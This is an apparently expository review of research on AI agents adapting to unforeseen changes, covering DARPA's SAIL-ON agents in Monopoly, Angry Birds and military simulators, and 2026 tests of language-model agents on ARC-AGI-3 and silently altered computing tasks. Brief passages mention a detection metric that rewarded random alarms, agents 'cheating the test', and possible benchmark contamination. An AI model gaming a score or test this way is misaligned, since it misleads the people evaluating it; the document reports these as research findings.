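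Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, distinguish complexity, the range of possibilities in a domain, from difficulty, the challenge a particular novelty poses. They give the example of an underwater vehicle whose software, like its simulator, treated every change in a sensor reading as a real change in the surroundings. Readings vary constantly in the sea, so the vehicle may replan endlessly and drift off course. Its engineers solved the problem by grouping similar readings.

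A follow-up, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), proposes estimating a domain's complexity from its dimensionality, sparsity and diversity. This may help to predict difficulty, but it can't determine it, because difficulty also depends on the agent. For example, doubling gravity is a large change to CartPole, but it might not matter to an agent that always pushes towards the side on which the pole is falling. In 2025 Holder and colleagues concluded that there was still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty beforehand.

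### What the programme learned

DARPA's original plan treated identifying a novelty, characterising it and acting on it as parts of one ability. The main lesson Holder and colleagues draw is that good performance did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents that could not adapt still did well because the way they chose actions did not depend on the details that had changed. The CartPole agent, for example, had no reserve to draw on and learned nothing, but it didn't need an accurate value for gravity.

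Detection also uses resources. An agent that spends several games testing whether a die is loaded may lose those games, and what it learns may not make up for the losses. Holder and colleagues therefore advise designers to balance exploring a change against exploiting what the agent already knows about it.

Characterising the novelty added little to agents' ability to adapt, although the final phase required it. This may be because an agent can't work out what to do from a label such as "relations". If the rooks and bishops swap places, for example, a chess program can see the new positions and plan from them without the label. The finding is more credible because it goes against the programme's own design. The four people who reported it include Ted Senator, who had managed the programme for DARPA, and Bryan Loyall, who had worked on one of its agents. However, they don't give detailed results,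 so readers can't tell how large the effects were.

Perceptual tasks turned out to be different in kind from games like Monopoly, where an agent can buy Boardwalk, try to build on it and see what happens. An image classifier can't learn the name of an unknown animal by examining the image further, so somebody has to supply the label.

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) examines agents whose strategies are fixed, since updating a system already in use may be impossible or too slow. The agents' robustness varied greatly when the payoffs changed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about cooperation and betrayal, or when the permitted actions changed in poker. Success in the ordinary game did not guarantee that an agent would withstand these changes, so relying on resilience without testing it is risky.

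### Is the generator only another list?

Someone has to write the software that produces the surprises, so the surprises are, in a sense, foreseen. Boult and colleagues argue more generally that any theory that constructs novelties from defined worlds and a list of transformations is incomplete, because those worlds and transformations together make up a closed world. On this view, SAIL-ON replaced one closed world with a larger one.

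The firewall partly resolves this problem. The evaluators knew every change in their library, but the agents' designers did not, and it is the designer's list of dangers that limits a robust planner or a robot trained in simulation. Hiding the tests also addresses DARPA's complaint about designers who set their own.

The separation was not complete, though. The agent designers knew the eight types, helped to revise them, and met the evaluators about every six months. Kejriwal and Thomas published an example generator and occasionally released some of the novelties they had used, to help teams prepare for the rest. A designer who has seen one property change colour can make the agent check all the colours before every game, which is useful learning but makes later colour changes much less surprising. The evaluators also relied on good faith, since an agent might detect a change from an accidental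 clue in the data format instead of from the game.

DARPA foresaw the danger of a fixed list, so it preferred unpredictable generators to ones that picked from a large stock of prepared situations. But the Monopoly evaluation described by Kejriwal and Thomas used a library of about 45 to 50 novelties.

Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues argue in *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation* that novelties designed by people are biased and may not show whether an agent is ready for unknown unknowns. They wrote a program that alters an environment at random, using 24 kinds of transformation. For a standard planning problem about a data network, they calculate that a single transformation can produce at least 1,570,323 different environments. That is too many for anyone to read through, so a random choice can surprise even the people who wrote the program.

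This is a good reply to the objection that the evaluators foresaw each surprise, but not to the objection that the world is closed. The 24 transformations can build every one of the environments, just as every position in Go follows from the rules. Dannenhauer and colleagues also intend to filter out changes that an agent could not learn from, such as an unseen event that destroys the agent at once and leaves no clue to how to avoid it. The filter makes sense for a test of learning, but it removes the surprises against which only slack or a second robot could help.

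SAIL-ON's trials were similarly forgiving. An agent that goes bankrupt in one game of Monopoly starts the next with its money restored, so it can learn from the loss. It also has reliable information about the board, whereas the Cruise car in San Francisco had lost track of the woman it hit. And the evaluators tried to prevent novelties from crashing an agent merely because its software could not read the new data, which is quite likely to happen outside a laboratory.

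Secrecy also makes it hard for outside reviewers to verify the results. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the separation essential. The scores can be used to compare agents that faced the same hidden changes, but not to predict how often an agent would fail in the field, because nobody knows how closely the evaluators' library resembles the surprises that occur there.

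## How SAIL-ON's agents coped when the rules changed

SAIL-ON's agent designers did not know which surprises their agents would meet, but they could decide which parts of its model an agent could change during play. A Monopoly program might store Boardwalk's rent as a fixed number, or it might look up the current rent before every move. Looking it up protects the program against an unforeseen rent rise, but not against a new kind of square that charges something other than rent.

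### A Monopoly player that updates its prices

Programs that play chess or Go look many moves ahead. This is much harder in Monopoly, where dice, cards and three opponents' decisions greatly increase the number of possible futures. SAIL-ON's evaluators also limited each game to three hours. A large neural network trained beforehand would not have been prepared for unknown changes to the game. A team from Arizona State University and Tufts University therefore built an agent that looks only one move ahead. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* reports that it beat the programme's other Monopoly agents on most measures.

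For each possible move, the agent estimates how much money the resulting position is worth. It adds up the value of its unmortgaged properties, the rent it expects to receive minus the rent it expects to pay over the next five turns, and the same balance over five trips round the board. It also counts the rent it could earn by owning and building on every property of one colour, halved for each property of that colour it still lacks. If a complete set would earn 800 dollars, the agent counts 400 with one property missing and 200 with two missing.

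The halving rule adjusts automatically when the evaluators give Boardwalk its own colour. Normally, a player who owns only Boardwalk lacks Park Place, so the agent halves the rent. After the change, no property is missing, so the agent counts the full rent. The designers chose the rule partly because they thought the size of a colour set might change, so they had anticipated this kind of novelty to some extent.

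During play, the agent compares the game with a stored list of expected values, such as rents and the chances of each dice roll. It can read some of the actual values from the board, but it learns others only by acting, for example by selling a property and seeing how much money it receives. To spot a loaded die, it keeps a running estimate of how often each face comes up. Suppose it starts as if it had seen every face ten times. After 60 real rolls with 20 sixes, it puts the chance of a six at 30 in 120, or 25 per cent, instead of one in six. It uses the new estimate in its next move.

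The agent also refuses moves that would leave it without enough cash to cover the worst card it could draw or the highest rent it could owe in the next round. This reserve would also help it pay for a stretched tax square.

Each trial consisted of 100 games against three opponents with a simple fixed strategy, and included one lasting change. The evaluators sorted the changes into new classes of property or action, new attributes such as rents and mortgage rates, and new representations such as the order of the squares or how properties were grouped by colour.

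| Change | Trials detected | Games won | Games won by best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
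| Representation, medium | 32% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent detected the hard attribute changes in 75 per cent of trials and the hard representation changes in 32 per cent, but it won more often under the representation changes. This fits the conclusion Holder and colleagues drew from the whole programme, that good performance did not depend directly on accurate detection.

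Nobody on the team could explain individual results, because the evaluators kept the changes secret even after the test. The agent's design suggests a partial explanation. Rents, mortgage rates and colour groups are values in its estimates that it can update. When one of them changes, the agent can revalue its properties while its three opponents play on as before, so a change can increase its lead. This may be how it reached 94.4 per cent. A new class of property or action may have no place in the estimates at all, and under the hard class changes the agent won little more than the 25 per cent expected of an equal player in a four-player game. This does not fully account for the results, since the agent stayed ahead of its competitors under the easy and medium class changes. The competitor won 43.2 per cent under the hard changes, so good play was still possible there.

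All of this agent's estimates concern Monopoly. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system intended to work in many domains, recognise a change at once, work out its nature from a few observations, and plan accordingly. To save effort, the system is meant to do this only for changes that affect the task. A chess program limited this way would not investigate an opponent who merely takes longer over each move.

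### Predict, compare, repair

HYDRA, a system developed mainly at the Palo Alto Research Center, also works in several domains, including some where things keep moving even when the agent does nothing. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes how it adapts.

HYDRA starts with a model that people have written in a planning language, which separates the agent's actions from events and from processes that continue over time. In a model of Angry Birds, where the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs, a bird's flight is a process and its impact on a block is an event. Gravity is a separate number in the model, so a program can change it without changing anything else. In a neural network, information about gravity is spread across many connections, so it is hard to change without affecting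 other things the network has learned.

In a three-dimensional version of CartPole, HYDRA has to keep a pole upright on a cart for 200 steps by pushing the cart in any of four directions. Its planner searches for a series of pushes that keeps the pole up according to the model. HYDRA makes the pushes and records what happens. Then it runs the same pushes through the model and measures how far the prediction differs from the record:

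C = (1/n) × Σ γⁱ × (distance between observed and predicted state at step i)

Here n is the number of steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, because small measurement errors build up over time. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the distances over three steps are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The mismatch is then about 0.018, which is above the threshold of 0.009 that Mohan and colleagues set for CartPole, so HYDRA would start to search for a repair.

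HYDRA's designers listed in advance the quantities it may change and the size of each step. For CartPole there are 14, including gravity, the length of the pole, the mass of the cart and the strength of the pushes. HYDRA changes one quantity by one step, runs the recorded pushes through the altered model, and recalculates the mismatch. It keeps extending the most promising repairs, favoring those that need few steps, until one brings the mismatch below the threshold. Then it plans the next attempt with the repaired model.

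If the cart becomes ten times heavier, the right repair takes nine one-unit steps. Each step can raise or lower any one of 14 quantities, so there are 28 possible steps and about ten trillion sequences of nine. Many sequences lead to the same model and HYDRA does not try them all, but the search still took 19 seconds. When Mohan and colleagues allowed each repair to change only one quantity, there were at most 252 repairs of up to nine steps, and the search took 1.3 seconds.

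This restriction assumes that every surprise has a single cause. Mohan and colleagues defend it by comparing surprises to machine faults. If two parts each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and fail independently, both will fail only once in 10,000 cases.

### Heavier carts, stronger gravity and extra logs

Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA's repairs on changes they expected it to handle. Their results therefore measure how well repair works when HYDRA can probably adjust the quantity that changed, not how often surprises would be of that kind. In CartPole, they scored each attempt by how long the pole stayed up.

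| Change | Effect at first | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cart ten times heavier | Score falls to about 40% | Full score in as few as six attempts |
| Pushes twice as strong | Score falls by 80 to 90% | Full score within a couple of attempts |
| Pushes four times as strong | Score falls by 80 to 90% | Recovery within a few attempts, after some wrong repairs |
| Gravity doubled | No significant fall | No repair attempted |
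| Gravity four times as strong | Slight fall | One repair attempted in 30% of trials |
| Gravity eight times as strong | Cart and pole uncontrollable | Repeated repairs, none of which helps |

Doubling gravity barely affected HYDRA because its plans still worked even though they assumed the wrong value for gravity. Boult and colleagues' CartPole agent had also been insensitive to changes in gravity. At eight times normal gravity, no push could keep the pole up, so even a perfect model would not have helped.

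For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network by reinforcement learning until it kept the pole up every time. When the cart became heavier, the network's score fell to about 20 per cent. It kept learning, but after 300 more attempts its score was still only about 40 per cent. This is strong evidence that correcting one number can be faster than retraining a network. The experiment did not include a policy that had learned to adapt from memory, like Liu and colleagues' walking policy, which would have been harder to beat.

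HYDRA's repairs are also easy to inspect. For the heavier cart, the repair added 9 to the cart's mass and left the other quantities unchanged. An engineer can check that change against the actual cart.

Angry Birds was harder because HYDRA's model describes the game's collapsing buildings only roughly, so the threshold had to be high enough that ordinary errors would not set off a repair. In a repair, HYDRA could change only the model's values for gravity, the speed of the birds and the toughness of the pigs. When Mohan and colleagues increased gravity after seven games, birds fell short of their targets and HYDRA's success rate dropped. The rate recovered by the 28th game, although some of the five trials took much longer than others.

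To detect changes in this game, HYDRA also used a classifier that flags unfamiliar objects and a neural network that predicts the score of each shot and flags large errors. The classifier misclassified a new orange bird as an ordinary red one, but HYDRA could still play. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the network's errors scored 0.91 at separating changed games from ordinary ones when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but only 0.53 when a storm pushed the birds off course.

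In a Minecraft-like world, the agent gathers materials and trades with other characters to build a pogo stick. The researchers made each tree yield 4, 6 or 10 logs instead of 2. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) classifies novelties by how they change the length of the best solution. Shortcut novelties, like this one, shorten it, barrier novelties lengthen it, and delta novelties leave it unchanged.

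An agent can easily miss a shortcut because its old plan still works. Balloch and colleagues give the example of a door that no longer needs a key, where an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key forever. HYDRA checks its predictions even when it succeeds, so it detected the extra logs after one game. It raised the number of logs in its model, planned shorter routes, and increased its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000.

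### Coping without an explanation

One Angry Birds level defeats any agent that always attacks the easiest pig first. When a bird hits the lower, easier pig, a wooden platform collapses and its blocks shield the other pig for the rest of the game. HYDRA's model has no parameter it can adjust to account for this. After repeated failures, HYDRA moves the first target to the end of its list and tries the others. In five trials, an agent without this tactic stopped winning altogether, while the agent that used it won about half its games. It lost the rest because the upper pig is hard to hit and the level provides only two birds.

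*OpenMIND*, by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, describes another SAIL-ON agent that relies more heavily on such tactics. The agent forms hypotheses about a surprise and tests them by acting. If it finds an axe in the Minecraft-like world, it may test whether breaking trees with the axe takes less effort, and then keep using it. If it finds only a recipe for an axe, it should ignore the recipe, because making the axe takes more effort than it can save in one game.

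When no hypothesis helps, OpenMIND can remove the unfamiliar object or take any possible action. For example, if the Angry Birds screen shows no pigs and the game is not over, it shoots at something else. Musliner and colleagues found that these general tactics worked even when the agent had no explanation for the change. They also suggest that some random behaviour would help an agent get past obstacles it had never detected. An agent that chose its targets at random would sometimes hit the upper pig before the platform collapsed.

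These tactics work only where failure does little harm. An agent can lose several games of Angry Birds while it changes the order of its targets, but a robotaxi cannot safely try random manoeuvres beside an injured pedestrian.

Musliner and colleagues also found that the programme's detection score could reward random alarms. One of their detectors for Angry Birds raised alarms partly at random. When they removed it, false alarms fell, but so did the share of trials with a correct detection. Most trials contained a novelty, so an agent that raised occasional random alarms had a good chance of raising one after the novelty appeared.

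### People and agents in Angry Birds

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) compared agents with people in Angry Birds. They applied eight novelties, one for each of SAIL-ON's types, to five physical situations, in which the player has to apply one force, apply several forces, or make an object roll, fall or slide. They paired each of the 40 resulting kinds of task with an ordinary task that had a different solution.

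The tasks were designed so that no player could avoid the novelty. A slippery bowling lane, for example, affects every bowler, while a change to the lights above it might not matter. The old solution stops working as soon as the novelty arrives, so detecting the change is trivial and the test mainly measures adaptation.

The researchers tested 11 agents, including hand-written strategies, learning programs and one that played at random. People did far better than all of them. Some agents did well at ordinary tasks but much worse after a novelty appeared. Those that adapted typically took longer to do so than people.

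People's experience outside the game probably explains some of the gap. Anyone who has walked on ice or thrown a heavy ball can recognise similar effects in a game they have never played. HYDRA has three adjustable quantities for Angry Birds, so it would have far fewer explanations to choose from. The comparison still measures performance fairly, but it does not show that people cope better with effects that nobody has encountered.

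### An air strike in a simulator

Chadwick and colleagues matched SAIL-ON's eight types of novelty to military surprises, using the example of an air strike in which a fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store protected by two missile launchers. An embassy near the target might be an object novelty, and a launcher with a longer range might be an agent novelty. A launcher that starts to move is a novelty in the actions of others, and one that stops guarding the store to hunt the jet is a novelty in goals. The arrival of an enemy fighter is a novel event.

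Without novelty detection, the planning agent in this scenario does not recognise that the missiles' range has increased. It keeps sending aircraft along the same route, and the enemy shoots them down. The scenario treats the loss of several jets as acceptable.

In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues moved HYDRA into detailed military simulators, where it had to send aircraft to destroy a radar station while avoiding surface-to-air missiles. CartPole advances in regular steps, so HYDRA can compare each predicted state with the actual one. In the military simulators, several aircraft act at once and their actions take varying amounts of time, so the predicted and actual states do not correspond one to one.

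The researchers therefore had HYDRA compare only the end of each battle with the end it had planned. They gave the loss of an aircraft much more weight than a small error in a target's condition. They also added reports that arrive after a battle, such as news that a strike destroyed a site on the no-fire list. HYDRA could then make five kinds of repair: mark an area of bad weather, mark a no-fly area, place a protected site near a target, change the range of an enemy missile, or change how much damage an enemy site can withstand. The team chose these by hand because searching over every variable in the model would have taken too long.

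Handling bad weather required a further change to HYDRA. If an aircraft fails to arrive, a storm anywhere on its route could be the cause. HYDRA assumes a storm in one square of the map, plans around it, and tries a different square if the next battle also fails. Chao and colleagues added a memory so that it would not retry squares. In one campaign in the simpler of the two simulators, with a storm three squares from the start, HYDRA needed three repairs.

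Each campaign had 20 battles, with one novelty present from a randomly chosen battle onwards. The table compares HYDRA with a version that could not detect or repair anything. The results are from the more detailed simulator and cover only the battles after the change.

| Change | Target destroyed, no repair | Target destroyed, HYDRA | Aircraft survived, no repair | Aircraft survived, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
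| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Tougher target | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

When the change was a protected site beside the target, the version without repair destroyed the site every time. HYDRA destroyed it in just 5 per cent of battles, because it called off the mission after the first report. The designers considered this the only acceptable response.

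HYDRA clearly coped better after a change, but it did worse before some of the changes. In the campaigns with longer missile range, it destroyed the target in 78 per cent of the ordinary battles, compared with 100 per cent for the version without repair. It also raised false alarms in 22 per cent of them, which probably caused the failures. Chao and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to a model that does not yet cover all the simulator's ordinary randomness. In a real air force, the losses from false alarms would therefore outweigh the benefit of repair if surprises were rare enough.

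Some repairs in the simpler simulator also failed because of chance. After HYDRA increased the missiles' range in its model, its aircraft still sometimes flew within reach of them. Half the time every aircraft dodged the missiles, and half the time the enemy destroyed one while another hit the target. HYDRA's model predicts that all the aircraft will survive, and no available change could make it predict a result that varies from battle to battle.

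### How far this resembles friction

Chao and colleagues illustrate their types of novelty with real events. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane that its operators had thought was out of reach. A steam-powered ironclad warship proved unexpectedly hard to sink. A sandstorm caught a rescue helicopter on its way to free captive embassy staff.

The sandstorm is close to what Clausewitz meant by friction, and the simulator reproduces part of that friction. Missiles miss, aircraft arrive early or late, and small variations add up, so a good plan can fail even when nothing new has happened. The false alarms show how hard it is to tell novelty from bad luck in these conditions.

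But friction usually involves many difficulties at once, while each SAIL-ON campaign had one novelty, which then stayed the same. Chadwick and colleagues describe NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, where several difficulties coincided. Serbian troops were steadier and better equipped than expected. Their missiles and guns forced aircraft to fly higher, which made targets harder to find, and the Serbs unexpectedly limited their radar emissions. Allied crews also faced bad weather and difficult terrain. An opponent who surprises an air force in one way is likely to do so in others, so the argument that independent faults seldom coincide does not apply.

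HYDRA also repairs its model only between battles, and it schedules every aircraft's actions at the start of each one. The helicopter crew in the sandstorm could not have waited until the next mission for a repair. Chao and colleagues list adaptation during a mission as future work.

### Strategies that never change

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, from February 2026, measures how agents perform when they cannot repair their strategies after a game changes. It reports tournaments between 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and between 10 strategies for two-player poker, run with the same strategies before and after the games were changed. There were 20 changes to the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and five to the poker rules, such as letting a straight beat a flush.

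Suppose one player always cooperates and the other always defects. With ordinary payoffs, the defector gets 5 points per round and the cooperator gets 0. If the experimenters swap these two payoffs, the cooperator wins every round, although neither player behaves differently. Doubling every payoff does not change who wins.

To measure how disruptive a change is, the researchers compare each strategy's share of wins against every other strategy before and after the change. If one strategy's share against another falls from 0.7 to 0.4, that pair contributes 0.3. The average over all pairs is the change's "global impact". They also calculate each strategy's average result under each change, which shows whether it is consistently good or only suited to the original game.

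Some Prisoner's Dilemma strategies were surprisingly resilient, while seemingly harmless rule changes hurt certain poker strategies. The researchers present this fragility as evidence that agents need to learn. But their tournaments included no adaptive agent, so the results show only how much damage a change can do. HYDRA's false alarms are a reason to doubt that adding repair would always improve an already resilient strategy.

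### Does repair depend on the designers' building blocks?

HYDRA changes only the quantities its designers listed, so it can repair its model accurately only if the list covers the change. If its Angry Birds model has no wind, for example, it cannot add a storm. OpenMIND could learn that an axe is useful, but it could not yet hypothesize that breaking a block yields more than one log, which Musliner and colleagues list as future work. HYDRA handled that change after one game because the number of logs was on its list. Whether an agent can describe a change therefore depends on what its designers thought to include.

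An agent can sometimes cope with a change without describing it accurately, though. In the simpler military simulator, some campaigns introduced advanced enemy jets, a change that none of HYDRA's five kinds of repair described. HYDRA often responded to its losses by increasing the range of the enemy missiles in its model. This was the wrong explanation, but it made HYDRA plan routes further from the missiles, and those routes also avoided the jets. HYDRA destroyed the target in every battle after the change, although only half of its aircraft survived. The missile range thus stood in for an unlisted cause, as traffic jams had stood in for a railway strike in the delivery robot's model.

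An accurate explanation matters more when the situation changes again, because a wrong repair can then fail. If the air force destroyed the missile launcher, HYDRA's model would show the area as safe even though the jets were still there, whereas an accurate explanation would keep the aircraft away. SAIL-ON's trials with one lasting novelty did not test a second change like this.

Designers can add more building blocks, but each one makes the search longer and gives HYDRA more ways to explain the same defeat. Chao and colleagues found that almost any event that saved the target without the loss of an aircraft could look like a tougher target. A longer list would make such confusions more common when HYDRA has only one battle's result to go on, and it would need more battles to tell the explanations apart.

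## Language-model agents in unknown games and silently changed environments

HYDRA could repair only the quantities on its designers' list. An agent built on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, has no such list and can describe a new kind of rule in words or write a program for it. In principle, it could add a storm to a model of Angry Birds that had no wind. In 2026, some researchers tested such agents on games they had never seen, without telling them the rules. Others gave them an ordinary computing task and quietly changed something that the usual solution depends on.

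### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the researcher François Chollet. The foundation explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. The prompt tells an agent that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

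In the game cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to combine these actions to copy a pattern shown in a corner of the screen. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies the game only by this code because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can bounce, and that some pursue goals. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games with less than half the code of two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

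Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private and uses 55 of them to test companies' models, so a model's developers should not know the rules of those games in advance. The 55 games pass through the companies' servers during testing, and ARC Prize relies on agreements that the companies will not keep the data.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly an agent learns as well as whether it wins. If a typical human player completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is

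(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent.

If a person takes 10 actions and an agent takes 20, the agent scores 25 per cent. At 50 actions it scores 4 per cent, and the testers stop it. Only moves in the game count, so the agent can reason for any length of time before each one.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that matches the human action count on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores 40 per cent. An agent that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent.

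A very low score can therefore hide some successes. An agent that matched people on the first level of four of the 55 games, and completed no other levels, would score about 0.5 per cent overall.

### The human players

ARC Prize collected the human counts from members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 people, who received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions.

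ARC Prize describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, meaning that for each game, at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. It does not mean that a typical person finishes them all. Among the public games, all ten players solved the easiest, but only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest. ARC Prize's figures for all 25 games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

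The human count for each level is the median among players who completed it. Because this excludes people who got stuck, most visitors to the test centre would probably score well below 100. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but changed this in April because one lucky early choice could set a target that nobody else could reach by reasoning.

These completion rates may not hold for the private games. The original paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the 55 games it uses to test companies' models.

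### What a harness adds

A language model only turns one text into another. The program around it, called a harness, sends it each new picture, carries out the action it outputs, and controls how much of the past is included in its input. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so a few hundred moves can produce more text than fits in the model's input at once.

A harness can also contain its designers' ideas about the test. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses with three of the public games in mind. One, from Duke University, let the model write code to search the record of its past moves. With this harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, compared with zero without it. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. Preparation for known games helped with some unknown games and not at all with others, as robust training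 methods did for robots.

ARC Prize therefore compares models on a minimal Standard harness, which is the same for every company. In it, the model keeps only the notes it writes itself. Since September 2026 ARC Prize has also used a Provider Adapter harness, which switches on the memory features that each company offers to all its customers. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations (compaction).

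### From under 1 per cent to 100

At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the later scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports how three recent models did on the Standard harness.

| Model | Company | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | May | 0.4% | 0.4% |
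| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, reached 99.1 per cent in November. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent in late July, and most of the rise took place in about six weeks.

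Some other developers' models are still far behind. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10 per cent in September, and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8 per cent in October. In ARC Prize's own competition, whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, the best entry scored 72.6 per cent, according to Faisal.

### Why the scores rose

In May, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three common failures. In one, a model often identified what a key did but not why that mattered. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two.

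The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball.

In the third failure, an early success left Opus 4.7 more confident in a wrong model, like the gambler with the loaded die. It finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while falsely believing that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough to finish anyway. The second level depended on pushing shapes into place, and Opus 4.7 kept its theory and never recovered.

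Better memory removed part of the problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction. It then finished all six levels of the paint game, while no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a larger change in September. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of each game and recorded them in its own compact notation, along with object positions, the effect of each control and the order of its next moves. With the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the human count on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Memory still mattered a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting with this harness, compared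 with 62.7 per cent at its highest setting without it.

GPT-6 Astra wrote separate programs for each game when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Unlike HYDRA, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own model of the game and could add a patrol to that model when it encountered one.

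The same method had already worked with older models when people built it into the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games this way, compared with 13 per cent in ARC Prize's own test. The team replayed low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result, which raises the total somewhat. Another harness, listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, scored 99.9 per cent on the public games. It requires the model to show that a proposed rule would have reproduced every recorded move before the model can make a new move. The designers of these harnesses could study the public games beforehand, so the private scores are better evidence of learning.

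Even those scores could reflect practice on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier tests, which were picture puzzles. While solving one, a Google model used the test's standard numbering of colours, although its prompt had not mentioned it. Companies could also generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones to reduce the benefit of such training, but the published scores don't show how much practice each model had.

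The agents' learning was also expensive. The 99.9 per cent run cost about 19,000 dollars, or roughly 340 dollars a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about 13 dollars for each game they attempted. The score counts only moves, so an agent can think at length between them without penalty. That is always possible in a game that waits for the player, but often not when driving.

### Breaking one assumption

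The other kind of test changes the environment but keeps the task the same. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer, for example to process files or train a small model. Such an agent relies on many unstated assumptions. It may save its results in a certain folder without checking that it can write there. Singh and colleagues made the folder read-only without telling the agent, and kept the instructions and the test of success the same.

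The AGNI method builds these changes automatically. A strong model, GPT-5.5, first solves the ordinary task several times. It then studies the successful attempts, lists the assumptions they relied on, and proposes changes that would make one of those assumptions false. A change may affect what the agent can observe, how it can act, what it is allowed to do, or how the computer responds.

AGNI keeps a change only if the old solution now fails and a revised one works. GPT-5.5 must also solve the changed task at least once without being told about the change, and it must do so by adapting, not by cheating the test or avoiding the changed part.

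Seven models then attempted each task five times in its ordinary and changed forms. The table gives the share of successful attempts on 140 task pairs from a collection called Endless Terminals.

| Model | Ordinary task | Changed task | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
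| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
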